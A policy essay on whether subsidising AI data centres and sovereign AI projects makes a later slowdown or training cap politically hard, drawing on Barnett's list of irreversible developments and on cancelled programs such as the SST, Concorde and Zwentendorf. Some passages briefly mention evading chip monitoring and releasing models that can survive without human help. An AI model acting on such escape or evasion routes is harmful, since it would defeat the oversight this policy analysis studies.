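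Another objection is that, in the model, society learns about the danger at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. In practice, people discover many problems by using a system. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and say it could justify adopting the technology in a few sectors as an experiment. They also note that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best.

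For AI policy, the model's greatest limitation may be that it covers the use of a technology, not its development. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate even if nobody uses it, so waiting reduces output somewhat but does not slow progress. A training cap would slow progress. The model therefore supports gradual use in hospitals or power grids more directly than it supports a cap.

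### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

The option to restrain AI is valuable only if it still exists when a government wants to use it. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 developments that could weaken or remove that option. Barnett assumes that governments would cap training runs by international agreement and gather AI chips into data centers that inspectors can monitor.

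| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new approaches to AI; creating a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new chip production; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a less favorable balance of power between countries |
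| Reversible | Ways to evade chip monitoring; AI companies' influence; states' refusal of inspections; lack of credible enforcement |

Barnett rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and technical knowledge as almost impossible to take back. The political obstacles that most concern critics of AI subsidies are therefore easier to reverse than technical knowledge.

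More efficient training is a good example. Each year it reduces the computation needed for a given ability by a factor that estimates put between 3 and 60. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and a cap forbids anything above 10²⁴. A developer could train that model within the cap after a little over four years at the slower rate, or after about 14 months at the faster one. To prevent this, a government would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research as well.

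Deleting a dangerous model does not solve the problem either, because a country that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to its rivals. Training produces many copies of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For the largest openly available models, the weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Barnett's analysis complicates the idea that building data centers makes restraint less likely. Large sites are easier to find and inspect than thousands of small ones, and Barnett recommends discouraging chip sales to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centers. A tax break that draws chips into a few huge campuses may strengthen the industry's lobby but also make a cap easier to enforce. Subsidies that spread advanced chip making to more countries could make enforcement harder, because inspectors would have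 more factories to watch.

Since nobody knows where the points of no return are, Barnett recommends acting early by tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them and requiring developers to report what their models can do. These steps cost much less than a halt.

The weakness of this argument is that if nobody can see the threshold, the argument can be used to justify acting at any time, including too early. Barnett gives no probabilities or dates, and the ratings of reversibility are judgments. Other work on option value at least compares what is lost by waiting with the chance of learning something useful. Monitoring also has irreversible risks, because a government that can watch every large cluster of chips might use that power against competitors or critics, and might not give it up when the danger had passed.

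The list also depends on the kind of restraint Barnett means. A government could lose track of many chips and still hold companies liable for harm or require them to publish safety tests. Barnett accepts that the analysis is less relevant to governments that would settle for weaker guarantees. Some losses may also be politically reversible, because unemployment or a serious accident could turn a public that depends on AI against it.

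### Building in order to bind a successor

Governments sometimes want to take options away from their opponents. In *Politics and the choice of durability*, Glazer (1989) showed that a government unsure whether its successor will support its projects has a reason to choose durable ones, even if short-lived ones would be cheaper.

Suppose a government wants a service that is worth $6 billion to its supporters in each of two terms. It can buy equipment that lasts one term for $3 billion, leaving the next government to replace it, or equipment that lasts both terms for $7 billion. A government certain of reelection would buy the short-lived equipment twice and save $1 billion. If it has only a 50 percent chance of reelection, and its opponents wouldn't replace the equipment, the short-lived equipment has an expected net value to its supporters of 3 + 0.5 × 3 = $4.5 billion. The durable equipment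 has a net value of 12 − 7 = $5 billion whoever wins, so the government chooses it despite the higher price. It would do so whenever its chance of reelection was below two-thirds.

Committing money can also reassure companies. In *Signaling Commitment by Excessive Spending*, Glazer and Proost (2008) argue that a leader who values a project can prove it by promising to spend a minimum amount, even if canceling would then cause waste. A chip supplier has more reason to build near a government-funded factory if it believes the government will finish that factory.

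It is hard to tell whether any government has chosen AI projects for this reason. A durable project may simply be a better one, and leaders also spend extravagantly for other reasons, such as prestige. Some assets bind a successor better than others. A new government can't easily remove a power line, and cancelling a long contract may entitle a company to compensation. Annual tax credits are much easier to undo, as the repeal of the clean energy subsidies showed.

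A government that favors restraint could use the same strategy. Barnett proposes that new AI chips include a mechanism that proves their location and that owners can't turn off. A later government could stop using the information, but the mechanism would still be in the chips if that government or the next one changed its mind.

### How quickly AI chips lose their value

AI chips are a poor way to bind a successor, because owners replace their servers about every five years as newer chips do more work for the same electricity. In 2025 Amazon cut the working life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, partly because AI technology was changing quickly.

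Virginia's legislative auditors found that about 68 percent of data center spending goes to equipment. If the equipment loses its value evenly over five years and everything else over 30, a $10 billion data center with that mix of spending would be worth $5.6 billion after three years and $2.7 billion after five. The owner would then have much less to lose from a halt than when the site opened, though its connection to the power grid may have become more valuable. Lenders could have more to lose than the owner if their loans last longer than the chips.

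A stranded asset is equipment or property that loses its value early because of a change in policy or markets. A government can limit the number of stranded chips by announcing a restriction several years ahead. Most of the chips companies already owned would be near the end of their lives when the restriction took effect, and companies would buy new ones knowing the rule.

But the industry's total stake doesn't shrink while companies keep buying. If purchases doubled every year and chips lasted five years, just over half of the chips in use would be less than a year old. A growing industry therefore has a large, recent investment to defend. Its stake would shrink only after purchases slowed, whether because of a crash, an electricity shortage or a policy.

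Rapid replacement also helps governments that want to monitor chips. A rule that applied only to new chips would cover more than half of the stock within a year if purchases kept doubling, and nearly all of it within five years even if purchases stayed flat. Exempting older chips matters less the faster the industry grows, although a determined developer could still hoard them.

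## National prestige and sovereign AI projects

A leader who announces a large AI project also puts their reputation at risk, and a reputation doesn't lose its value in five years as chips do. Many such projects are sovereign AI, meaning computing capacity or models that a state funds or sponsors so that it can control them. These projects employ few people and often have no users yet, so they have almost no constituency. Their sponsors may still hesitate to stop them because that would look like failure.

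A prestige stake is the standing a government or leader would lose if a publicly announced project stopped. It differs from an economic stake, such as jobs or tax revenue, and from a security rationale, the claim that the country would be less safe without the project. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would make up for the loss. Cash could replace lost revenue, and guaranteed access to an ally's computers might meet a security need, but neither would spare a leader the embarrassment of abandoning the project. A secret military data center may be vital to security yet carry no prestige stake, because the public would never learn that it had closed.

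Politicians usually give several reasons for sovereign AI projects. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing center, will run Britain's next national supercomputer. Its *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who said the machine would provide "sovereign computing power", reduce reliance on others and create jobs.

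### How prestige can keep a project going

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit. Canceling a project gives critics a date to point to and a person to blame. Letting a troubled project continue delays the blame, perhaps until someone else is in office.

The psychologist Barry Staw studied what he called escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a course of action after it goes badly. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), he asked 240 business students to play an executive funding research at a company with two divisions. Some students chose which division would get $10 million, learned how it had performed, and then split another $20 million between the two. Others made only the second decision, after learning that a previous executive had made the first. Students whose own choice had turned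 out badly gave that division about $13 million of the new money on average, while every other group gave the first-funded division less than $10 million. Staw concluded that people invest more to justify their own decisions. Guenzel's takeover study is consistent with this, since the bias shrank after a change of chief executive.

Low cost forecasts can add to the problem, because they make a project easier to announce, and a leader's name is already attached to it by the time the true cost emerges. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl examined 258 large transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28 percent. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years, which led the researchers to suspect that promoters were deliberately understating costs.

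This pattern may only partly apply to public supercomputers. Britain promised "up to £750 million" for the Edinburgh machine and left its exact size to be decided later. If chips are expensive, the government can buy fewer without many voters noticing.

### What governments have announced and what they have built

Sponsors publicize what they plan to spend more readily than what they have spent, so finished buildings are often the better guide to progress.

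| Project | Main sponsors | Money announced | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI gigafactories | EU, member states, private investors | €30 billion for seven sites | Bidding opened in July |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | G42, OpenAI, Oracle and others | $30 billion for the first gigawatt | Two buildings finished, for 200 megawatts |
| Oxagon campus, Saudi Arabia | Humain, DataVolt | Humain is seeking an initial $2.5 billion for data centers nationwide | Work begun on 100 of a planned 1,500 megawatts |
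| Edinburgh supercomputer | UK government | Up to £750 million | Steel frame finished, supplier not yet chosen |

Most of the €30 billion planned for AI gigafactories in the EU has not been committed. BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported that the EU was offering €10 billion. According to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, that figure includes matching money from member states, and the EU expects private investors to contribute another €20 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the money committed at about €1 billion. Haeck (2026), in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, reported that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain were backing plans for the largest sites. Each government's prestige could become tied to its own site, but for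 now each could withdraw without leaving a building half-finished.

Construction in the Gulf has gone further. The presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported the completion of the first two buildings in December 2026. They account for 4 percent of the planned 5 gigawatts. In Saudi Arabia, MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that construction had started at Oxagon, on the Red Sea. Humain belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund and, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, plans more than 6 gigawatts across the country. A slowdown now would therefore mainly cancel projects that have not yet been built.

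### The cancellation and revival in Edinburgh

In 2023 Britain's Conservative government announced funding for an exascale supercomputer, a machine that can perform a billion billion calculations a second. That October it chose Edinburgh as the preferred site, with installation to begin in 2025, according to EPCC's *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing* (2023).

Labour won the July 2024 election and within a month shelved the £800 million project, along with £500 million for other AI computing. BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that the university had already spent £31 million on housing for the machine. That was less than 4 percent of the project's price, so it gave ministers little reason to continue.

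Labour said the Conservatives had promised the money but never put it in the department's budget. The Conservatives replied that the department had been on course to underspend. In Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024), John Womersley, an adviser to the university, said people there knew the funding "wasn't nailed down" but had expected the project to go ahead.

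Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told a House of Lords committee that he had cut nothing because the program "did not exist in the first place." Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) also records his frustration at having to apologize for it. So the cancellation did damage the new government's standing, but Kyle could direct much of the blame at the people who had promised the program.

In June 2025 the same government brought the project back with up to £750 million. *UK Government U-turn on Edinburgh supercomputer project* (Villegas, 2025) describes months of argument between the parties over who had scrapped it. Labour also announced an extra £1 billion for AI computing, twice what it had withdrawn. Kyle compared the machine to the Clyde shipyards in the UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. Scotland was due to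 elect a new parliament eleven months later, which gave ministers an electoral reason to praise the machine.

Prestige did almost nothing to protect the project when a different party took power. A new government gains little from keeping a rival's promise and may gain something from showing that it was unfunded. Yet Labour finished Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that the Conservatives had started. The difference between the two projects suggests that signed contracts and allocated money protect a project better than an announcement does.

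The effect of prestige within Labour's own term is harder to judge. It may have encouraged ministers to revive the project as their own, but they also had new money from a spending review and an older national supercomputer to replace. The project has outlasted Keir Starmer's time as prime minister, although his successor, Andy Burnham, is also from Labour. The machine should be running before the next general election must be held, so the governing party may not change again during construction.

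The reversal didn't restore the original schedule. EPCC (2026) reports that the search for a supplier began in July 2026 and that the service should start in early 2028. The ten-month cancellation has therefore contributed to a delay of more than two years.

Prestige also favors new machines over old ones. EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) describes Narayan signing a steel beam at the site in September 2026. Ministers don't get such ceremonies for keeping an existing computer running. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, wrote that the public research funder had "inexplicably" decided to close the current national supercomputer, ARCHER2, more than a year before its replacement arrives.

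### How easily leaders give up prestige projects

The decision to drop the Edinburgh project could suggest that prestige hardly matters. If few people depend on a project, few will punish the leader who drops it, and saving £800 million is easily worth some embarrassing headlines.

Saudi Arabia further supports this view, because the same leadership announced a showpiece and then took money from it. NYU Stern's *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) reports that the kingdom has moved resources from NEOM, a proposed $500 billion megacity, toward AI infrastructure. But this replaced one prestigious project with another, partly on the same land, with AI infrastructure at Oxagon, NEOM's planned industrial port. Leaders may find it easier to abandon a showpiece when they have another to replace it. A government that wanted to end a sovereign AI project could look for a similar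 substitute.

The objection also weakens as a project gains users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE will be enough to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. If these institutions come to rely on it, ending the project would disrupt their work as well as embarrass its sponsor. Prestige could therefore protect a project until it has users who will defend it, much as Social Security's officials defended that program when few people received pensions.

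This protection should be more reliable in the UAE than in Britain, because no rival party can take office there. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the project. But if so few people make the decision, they could also reverse it without persuading a parliament.

### Iranian attacks on Gulf data centers

Gulf states had attracted technology companies partly by presenting themselves as safe places to invest. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbors that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video identifying Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its purported location.

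*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) is a Reuters investigation based on six people familiar with the project. They said the first phase would continue with added protection, but the rest would probably move from a single 10-square-mile campus to sites across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 said publicly that work was going as planned. By December, its subsidiary was preparing to start the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

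The attacks changed the design but did not end the commitment. Prestige may be part of the reason, since stopping after a public threat would have looked like giving in to Iran, and quietly revising the plan avoided an open retreat. But the UAE also wants non-oil income, its military wants secure computing, and its partners had their own reasons to continue. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that speakers at a forum in June expected major companies to stay. The war is therefore better evidence of the project's durability than of the reasons for it.

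By Barnett's reasoning, dispersing the sites could make a later slowdown harder to enforce, especially if some are underground. Protecting them will also increase the money the UAE has at stake.

Even so, the United States can probably do more to stop the campus than Iran can. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. Europe's gigafactories will need American chips too. If Washington adopted a slowdown that restricted chip exports, as Sanders's draft moratorium would, these projects would be short of chips, however much prestige their governments attached to them.

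### Whether leaders can gain prestige from safety

Governments can also seek prestige by restraining AI. In November 2023, less than a month after choosing Edinburgh for the supercomputer, the Conservatives hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

Later hosts kept the summits but changed the emphasis. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to promote €109 billion of investment. India held an AI Impact Summit in 2026. A country gains standing from hosting, and each new host can choose a theme that suits its ambitions. British priorities also shifted. In July 2024 the new Labour government asked Matt Clifford, who had helped organize the Bletchley summit, to draw up a plan for AI opportunities, including infrastructure.

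Burnham has now returned to AI safety. On November 30, 2026, he told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain will seek a deal when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office calls the proposed deal the Manchester Compact, after the city where Burnham was mayor (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

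Burnham's prestige depends partly on reaching an agreement, because a summit that ended without one would be a visible failure. But he would get most of the credit on the day of signing, whether or not the terms were strict. Since the G20 works by consensus, the easiest way to avoid failure would be to accept a weak text. Enforcing the agreement afterward would bring less attention, and if it prevented a disaster, few people would know. A new data center, by contrast, is a visible achievement that its sponsor can cite for years.

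Leaders could accept some restraints and keep both kinds of prestige. At a billion billion calculations a second, the Edinburgh machine would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the strictest training cap among the proposals described earlier, and about 32 years to reach the loosest, 10²⁷. AI training can use less precise arithmetic, which is faster, but even at ten times the speed the machine would need more than three years to reach the loosest cap. Britain could accept that cap and still open its supercomputer on time. European leaders would find a halt to data center construction much harder to accept, because it would stop the gigafactories they have already promised.

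## Large technology programs cancelled after heavy spending

Britain shelved the Edinburgh supercomputer after spending less than 4 percent of its price. Programs on which governments had already spent heavily are a harder test of the argument's conclusion that supporting a technology now makes it politically difficult to stop later. The US Congress ended three such programs between 1971 and 1993. In 1978, Austrian voters rejected a nuclear power plant that was ready to start. In all four cases, the president or chancellor at the time wanted to continue.

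### The American supersonic transport

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop a supersonic airliner. Britain and France had already agreed to build one, Concorde, and Pan American, the leading American overseas airline, had just reserved six. Kennedy limited the government's contribution to $750 million and expected manufacturers to pay at least a quarter of the development costs (Heppenheimer 1999, *The Space Shuttle Decision*).

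Kennedy also told Congress what might justify redirecting or ending the program. Engineers might fail to solve the technical problems, the aircraft might be uneconomic, or its sonic boom might disturb the public too much. (A sonic boom is the explosive noise that people hear on the ground all along a supersonic aircraft's path.)

All three things happened, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history written a few years after the program ended. Boeing had to give up its original wing design, and the planned weight rose from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds. A heavier aircraft makes a louder boom. When the government tested weaker booms over Oklahoma City for several months in 1964, over a quarter of the residents polled didn't think they could learn to tolerate them. President Nixon ordered two reviews in 1969. Both were unfavorable, and one recommended ending the program, but Nixon continued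 it. Kennedy's criteria had little effect because presidents could decide for themselves whether to apply them.

The program's defenders included Boeing, General Electric, the federal aviation agency and the main union federation, the AFL-CIO. Boeing was based in Washington state, whose senators, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, led committees that controlled money other senators wanted. After 19 senators voted against the program in 1967, Magnuson boasted, "I could have had half of those if I'd needed them."

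Organized opposition began that year, when William Shurcliff, a physicist, helped found the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. He ran it from his home in his spare time, and it grew to about 4,000 members. Environmental groups joined the campaign, and so did economists with very different politics, including Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith. The Transportation Department sent members of Congress a map of the subcontract money each state could expect. George Eads, an economist working with the opponents, replied with a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they received. Spreading contracts over many districts is less persuasive when legislators can compare the benefits with the cost to their own voters.

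The Senate voted against the program in December 1970 and again, by 51 to 46, in March 1971. Time's *How the SST Died* notes that Hubert Humphrey voted no although he owed a great deal to the unions, which had supported him for president. An aide to Magnuson later said that trading votes and twisting arms work when an issue is not nationally prominent. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics would predict this. The House voted in May to revive the program, but the Senate refused by 58 to 37.

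By March the government had spent about $860 million, according to Papers Past's *Supersonic flight*. That was two-thirds of the $1.3 billion it planned to invest, and no aircraft had flown. HistoryNet reports that supporters argued it was foolish to stop after spending so much.

HistoryLink attributes 7,500 layoffs to the cancellation. Boeing was already in a severe slump, mainly because airlines had stopped ordering aircraft, and employment in its commercial division had fallen from 83,700 in 1968 to under 30,000 by the end of 1970. Unemployment around Seattle reached 14 percent. These job losses were an argument for continuing the program, but the emphasis on jobs made many observers suspect that the program had become welfare for the aerospace industry.

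After the supersonic transport (SST) program was cancelled, the Senate voted 92 to 3 to compensate manufacturers and airlines that had invested in it, according to The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971). General Electric still uses an engine test facility built for the program. Germany later made much larger payments to owners of nuclear and coal plants.

### Concorde and the missing exit clause

Concorde used similar technology in the same decade and had worse cost overruns, yet Britain and France finished it. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002), a record of a seminar of former ministers, officials and engineers, reports that the cost rose about tenfold, from £170 million in 1962 to over £1.7 billion. The British cabinet had heard in 1962 that airlines might buy more than 400 supersonic airliners by 1975. The manufacturers built 16 Concordes for service, and only British Airways and Air France took them.

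The two governments had made their agreement a treaty. Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty* (1962) reproduces its seven articles, which cover how to share the work, costs and sales but not how to leave. The omission was deliberate. Christopher Benjamin, then a ministerial private secretary, asked Peter Thorneycroft, the minister who had done most of the negotiating, about the lack of an exit clause. Thorneycroft replied that nobody could start something so large with the French on the assumption of stopping. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, recalled hearing from colleagues that the aim was to prevent France from backing out.

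Britain's new Labour government decided in October 1964 to cancel Concorde, its joint project with France. Its lawyers warned that France could sue at the International Court of Justice and that Britain might have to pay about £200 million, more than twice its half share of the original cost estimate. The government gave up the attempt in January 1965.

Past spending can't explain that decision. In a June 1964 note to the previous prime minister, an adviser expected total spending on Concorde to reach no more than £50 million by the end of the year and thought Britain could write off its half (The National Archives, 1964). The adviser still warned that dropping Concorde "would not be practical politics" because it had become a symbol of modernization.

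Concorde later gained a constituency. By 1969 it employed 16,000 British workers, half of them in Bristol, according to the History of Government blog's *Concorde’s first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019). Tony Benn, the minister responsible, represented a Bristol seat and defended the project in cabinet. By then the government's lawyers put the chance of unacceptable costs from a lawsuit at fifty-fifty. Sir Philip Jones, who worked on Concorde for the government between 1967 and 1973, recalled that ministers considered canceling it every three to six months and would have done so if they could.

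By early 1974 officials from both countries had concluded that the market had almost disappeared. In July the British prime minister and the French president agreed to complete the 16 aircraft, in a conversation that one official said took 15 minutes. Benn had told Parliament in March that Britain could lose £200 million to £225 million on producing that many, on top of its development costs (Hansard (1974)).

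The treaty may have been weaker than ministers believed. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister in 1964, later heard hints that France would have accepted cancellation without going to court. He thought Britain could have arranged "a quiet funeral" by approaching the French confidentially, and that the abrupt public announcement saved the project by offending them. But Handel Davies, who worked closely with French officials, had no doubt that they intended to sue. Concorde eventually cost British taxpayers about £880 million, so even losing the case might have been cheaper, though inflation accounts for part of the difference between the two costs.

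Congress could cancel the American aircraft without asking another country, but the British cabinet believed it could not safely leave Concorde without French consent. The cabinet itself wanted to stop, so Parliament's weakness relative to Congress doesn't explain the different outcomes.

### The Clinch River breeder reactor

A breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The US government planned to build one on the Clinch River in Tennessee because it expected nuclear power to grow quickly and uranium to become scarce. Forecasts of that growth then fell year after year, which weakened the case for the plant.

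Congress had authorized $699 million for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor. By 1982 the estimated cost was $3.6 billion, according to GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982). The nuclear industry had promised to pay more than half of an early $400 million estimate, but its share fell to 3 percent as costs rose, according to *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* by the League of Conservation Voters, which opposed the plant. An industry is less convincing when it defends public spending on a project but won't increase its own contribution.

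Environmentalists objected to the danger of an accident and to the production of plutonium, which can be used in nuclear weapons. Some conservatives considered the plant a waste of money. President Carter opposed it too, but Congress kept funding it, and Carter complained of being "compelled to spend $15 million per month". President Reagan supported it, but a House committee voted against it in 1981, and the Senate saved it by one vote in 1982.

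In 1983 the Energy Department tried to save the Clinch River breeder reactor by asking private investors for $1 billion. GAO's *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) reported that the project had already cost $1.66 billion and needed another $2.5 billion, so about 40 percent of the total had been spent. On October 26, 1983, the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding, ending a project that Reagan supported and Carter had tried to stop.

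Stopping became more expensive with delay, as the argument's fifth premise predicts. In 1979 GAO estimated that ending the project would cost the government between $152 million and $350 million. Two years later the Energy Department's estimate was $248 million to $422 million (GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981)). But continuing would have cost several times as much, so stopping still made financial sense for anyone who thought the plant unnecessary.

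Contractors had excavated the site and made many of the components, but the plant had no operating staff who would lose their jobs. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, later chose the same site for a small reactor of a different kind.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider was to be a 54-mile circular tunnel in Texas where physicists would smash particles together to study the origin of matter. Local politicians expected it to bring 15,000 jobs. *Looking Back* (1993), published by the American Institute of Physics a week after the deciding vote against it, describes how the project's estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to nearly $11 billion.

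The House voted to end the Superconducting Super Collider in 1992, but House and Senate negotiators restored its funding. In October 1993 the House voted against it again, by 282 to 143, and its supporters in the Senate gave way. President Clinton regretfully signed the bill that ended the project. By then it had cost about $2 billion and was one-fifth complete, with nearly 15 miles of tunnel dug.

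The main objection to the collider was the budget deficit. Few people in Congress disputed the science, and there was no safety movement against the project. Of the 113 newly elected representatives who voted, 81 opposed the collider, and many of those 81 had promised to cut spending. An investigation had also found lavish spending at the project's headquarters, including $56,000 on potted plants (Time's *The $2 Billion Hole*).

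Senator Bennett Johnston defended the Superconducting Super Collider by pointing to the $2 billion and 10,000 employees already committed to it. Senator Dale Bumpers answered that he would rather spend the next $640 million on the causes of crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*. Physicists were also divided. APS's *Congress Cancels Funding for the SSC* describes how researchers in other fields, such as the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson, saw the collider as a competitor for funding. Those researchers did not receive the savings after the project ended.

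NASA's planned space station is the best evidence that widely spread jobs can protect a program. In June 1993 it survived a House vote by one vote, in the same week that the Superconducting Super Collider lost by 130. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) points out that the station had many of the same problems as the collider but supported far more jobs in more places. A spokesman for the collider agreed that the project was large enough to attract attention but employed too few people across the country to be safe.

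Congress redirected the year's $640 million to closing the project. The tunnel and laboratory buildings remained. American physicists took a larger part in the Large Hadron Collider in Europe, so cancelling the American collider moved some of the research abroad.

### Austria's finished nuclear plant

The Zwentendorf plant, on the Danube near Vienna, was to be the first of six in Austria. It had every permit it needed, and according to Meadows (1987), builders completed it in 1978 for 8 billion schillings, or about a billion dollars at 1987 values.

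An alliance of opponents claimed up to half a million members, and some went on hunger strike outside parliament. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, agreed to a referendum. On November 5, 1978, 50.47 percent voted against the plant (Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*), a majority of about 30,000 votes. Kreisky had hinted at resigning if he lost, so some people may have voted no to remove him. He stayed in office, and his party won a larger majority the next year.

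The anti-nuclear group PLAGE recalls that "We can't waste all that money!" was the strongest argument for starting the plant. A sound version of this argument was that a finished plant could have produced electricity for decades at little further building cost. Opponents were therefore asking voters to give up a real benefit for safety, and a narrow majority voted to do so.

Parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978, but the owners kept the plant until 1985, when they decided to close the company and began selling the fuel and parts. Employees found other jobs in the energy industry or at German nuclear plants. Zwentendorf's *After the referendum* gives the total cost, including maintenance and closure, as 14 billion schillings. If Meadows's figure for construction is right, the owners spent most of another 6 billion maintaining and then closing a plant that never ran.

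### Which causes recur

The table compares the four canceled programs with Concorde.

| Factor | Supersonic transport | Clinch River | Super Collider | Zwentendorf | Concorde |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of contracts | Many states, unevenly | Tennessee and suppliers elsewhere | Mostly Texas | One site | Two countries; half the British workers in Bristol |
| Organized defenders | Many: manufacturers, unions, aviation agency | Several: Energy Department, nuclear industry | Few: Texas politicians, particle physicists | Few: electricity companies, national government | Many: manufacturers, unions, French government |
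| Cost growth | At least 1.7 times, for the government's share | 6 times | Nearly 3 times | Not a main issue | 10 times |
| Original rationale | Weaker, as Concorde looked unlikely to sell | Weaker, as nuclear forecasts fell | Largely intact | Disputed | Gone by 1974 |
| Rival claims on the budget | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak, as the plant was finished | Strong |
| Change of government | New president kept it | Carter opposed it, Reagan supported it | New president supported it, new representatives mostly did not | None | Three changes of party in Britain |
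| Safety or environmental movement | Strong | Strong | None | Strong | Strong in the United States |

All three cancelled American programs faced rising costs and competition for money, and three of the four cases involved a safety or environmental movement. But Concorde survived despite having the worst cost growth, losing its market and going through three changes of government. These factors better explain why people wanted to stop a program than whether anyone could.

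The procedure for stopping a program seems to have mattered more. Congress voted on money for the American programs almost every year, so opponents could lose several votes and still end a program by winning one. Clinch River survived by one vote and was cancelled a year later. Austria put the decision to voters, and the chancellor could not overrule them without great political damage. The British cabinet had no comparable opportunity to stop, or believed it had none.

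In all four cancellations, the people who made the final decision also had less of their own reputation at stake than the leader defending the program. This is consistent with Staw and Guenzel's finding that people are slowest to abandon projects they chose themselves. It isn't a complete explanation, because many of the senators who ended the supersonic transport had previously voted for it.

In every case, supporters appealed to the money already spent and lost. The magazine American Heritage suggests that the American aircraft might have survived if it had been further along, with more money spent and more jobs at stake. Even a finished project can fail, as Zwentendorf did, though a shift of 15,000 votes would have saved it.

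The restriction that replaces a cancelled program can last for decades. Austria's ban on nuclear power is still law. The US aviation agency banned supersonic commercial flight over land after the country's supersonic program was cancelled, and that rule stood for half a century. Neither country had a company that operated the banned technology and could campaign for repeal.

### What the cases can say about AI

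These four programs are in the comparison because they ended, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments stop projects after heavy spending. Many such projects survive, as the space station and Concorde did. The four cases do show that billions in spending, thousands of jobs and a president's support don't always prevent cancellation.

None of the canceled programs had users, either. Nobody had flown on the American aircraft or drawn power from Zwentendorf. A ban on today's general-purpose AI models would take them away from about a billion users.

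International competition was also weaker. Kennedy began the American program because of Concorde, but by 1969 government advisers doubted Concorde would be viable. Although Concorde and a Soviet rival were already flying, most senators did not think losing the race would do much harm. Lawmakers who believe China could overtake American AI developers have a much stronger reason to continue supporting them.

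Private AI companies differ from these programs most importantly in who funds them, because Congress ended its three programs by refusing to fund them and has no yearly vote on the money investors give OpenAI or Anthropic. The 747, which Boeing developed in the same years at its own risk, is a closer parallel. Boeing's bank debt reached $1.2 billion, then a corporate record, and the company nearly went bankrupt. Lenders could have stopped the 747 by refusing Boeing more credit, but Congress would have had to ban the project.

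The rule on supersonic flight forbade an activity, as a training cap would. Boeing had expected to sell up to 1,200 supersonic aircraft without such a rule and 500 with it, a difference of $28 billion at the planned price. It would have had a strong reason to fight the rule, but Congress had already ended the program by the time the rule came, so Boeing had no supersonic sales to lose. Governments would have to impose a training cap while AI companies were still growing and had customers to support them.

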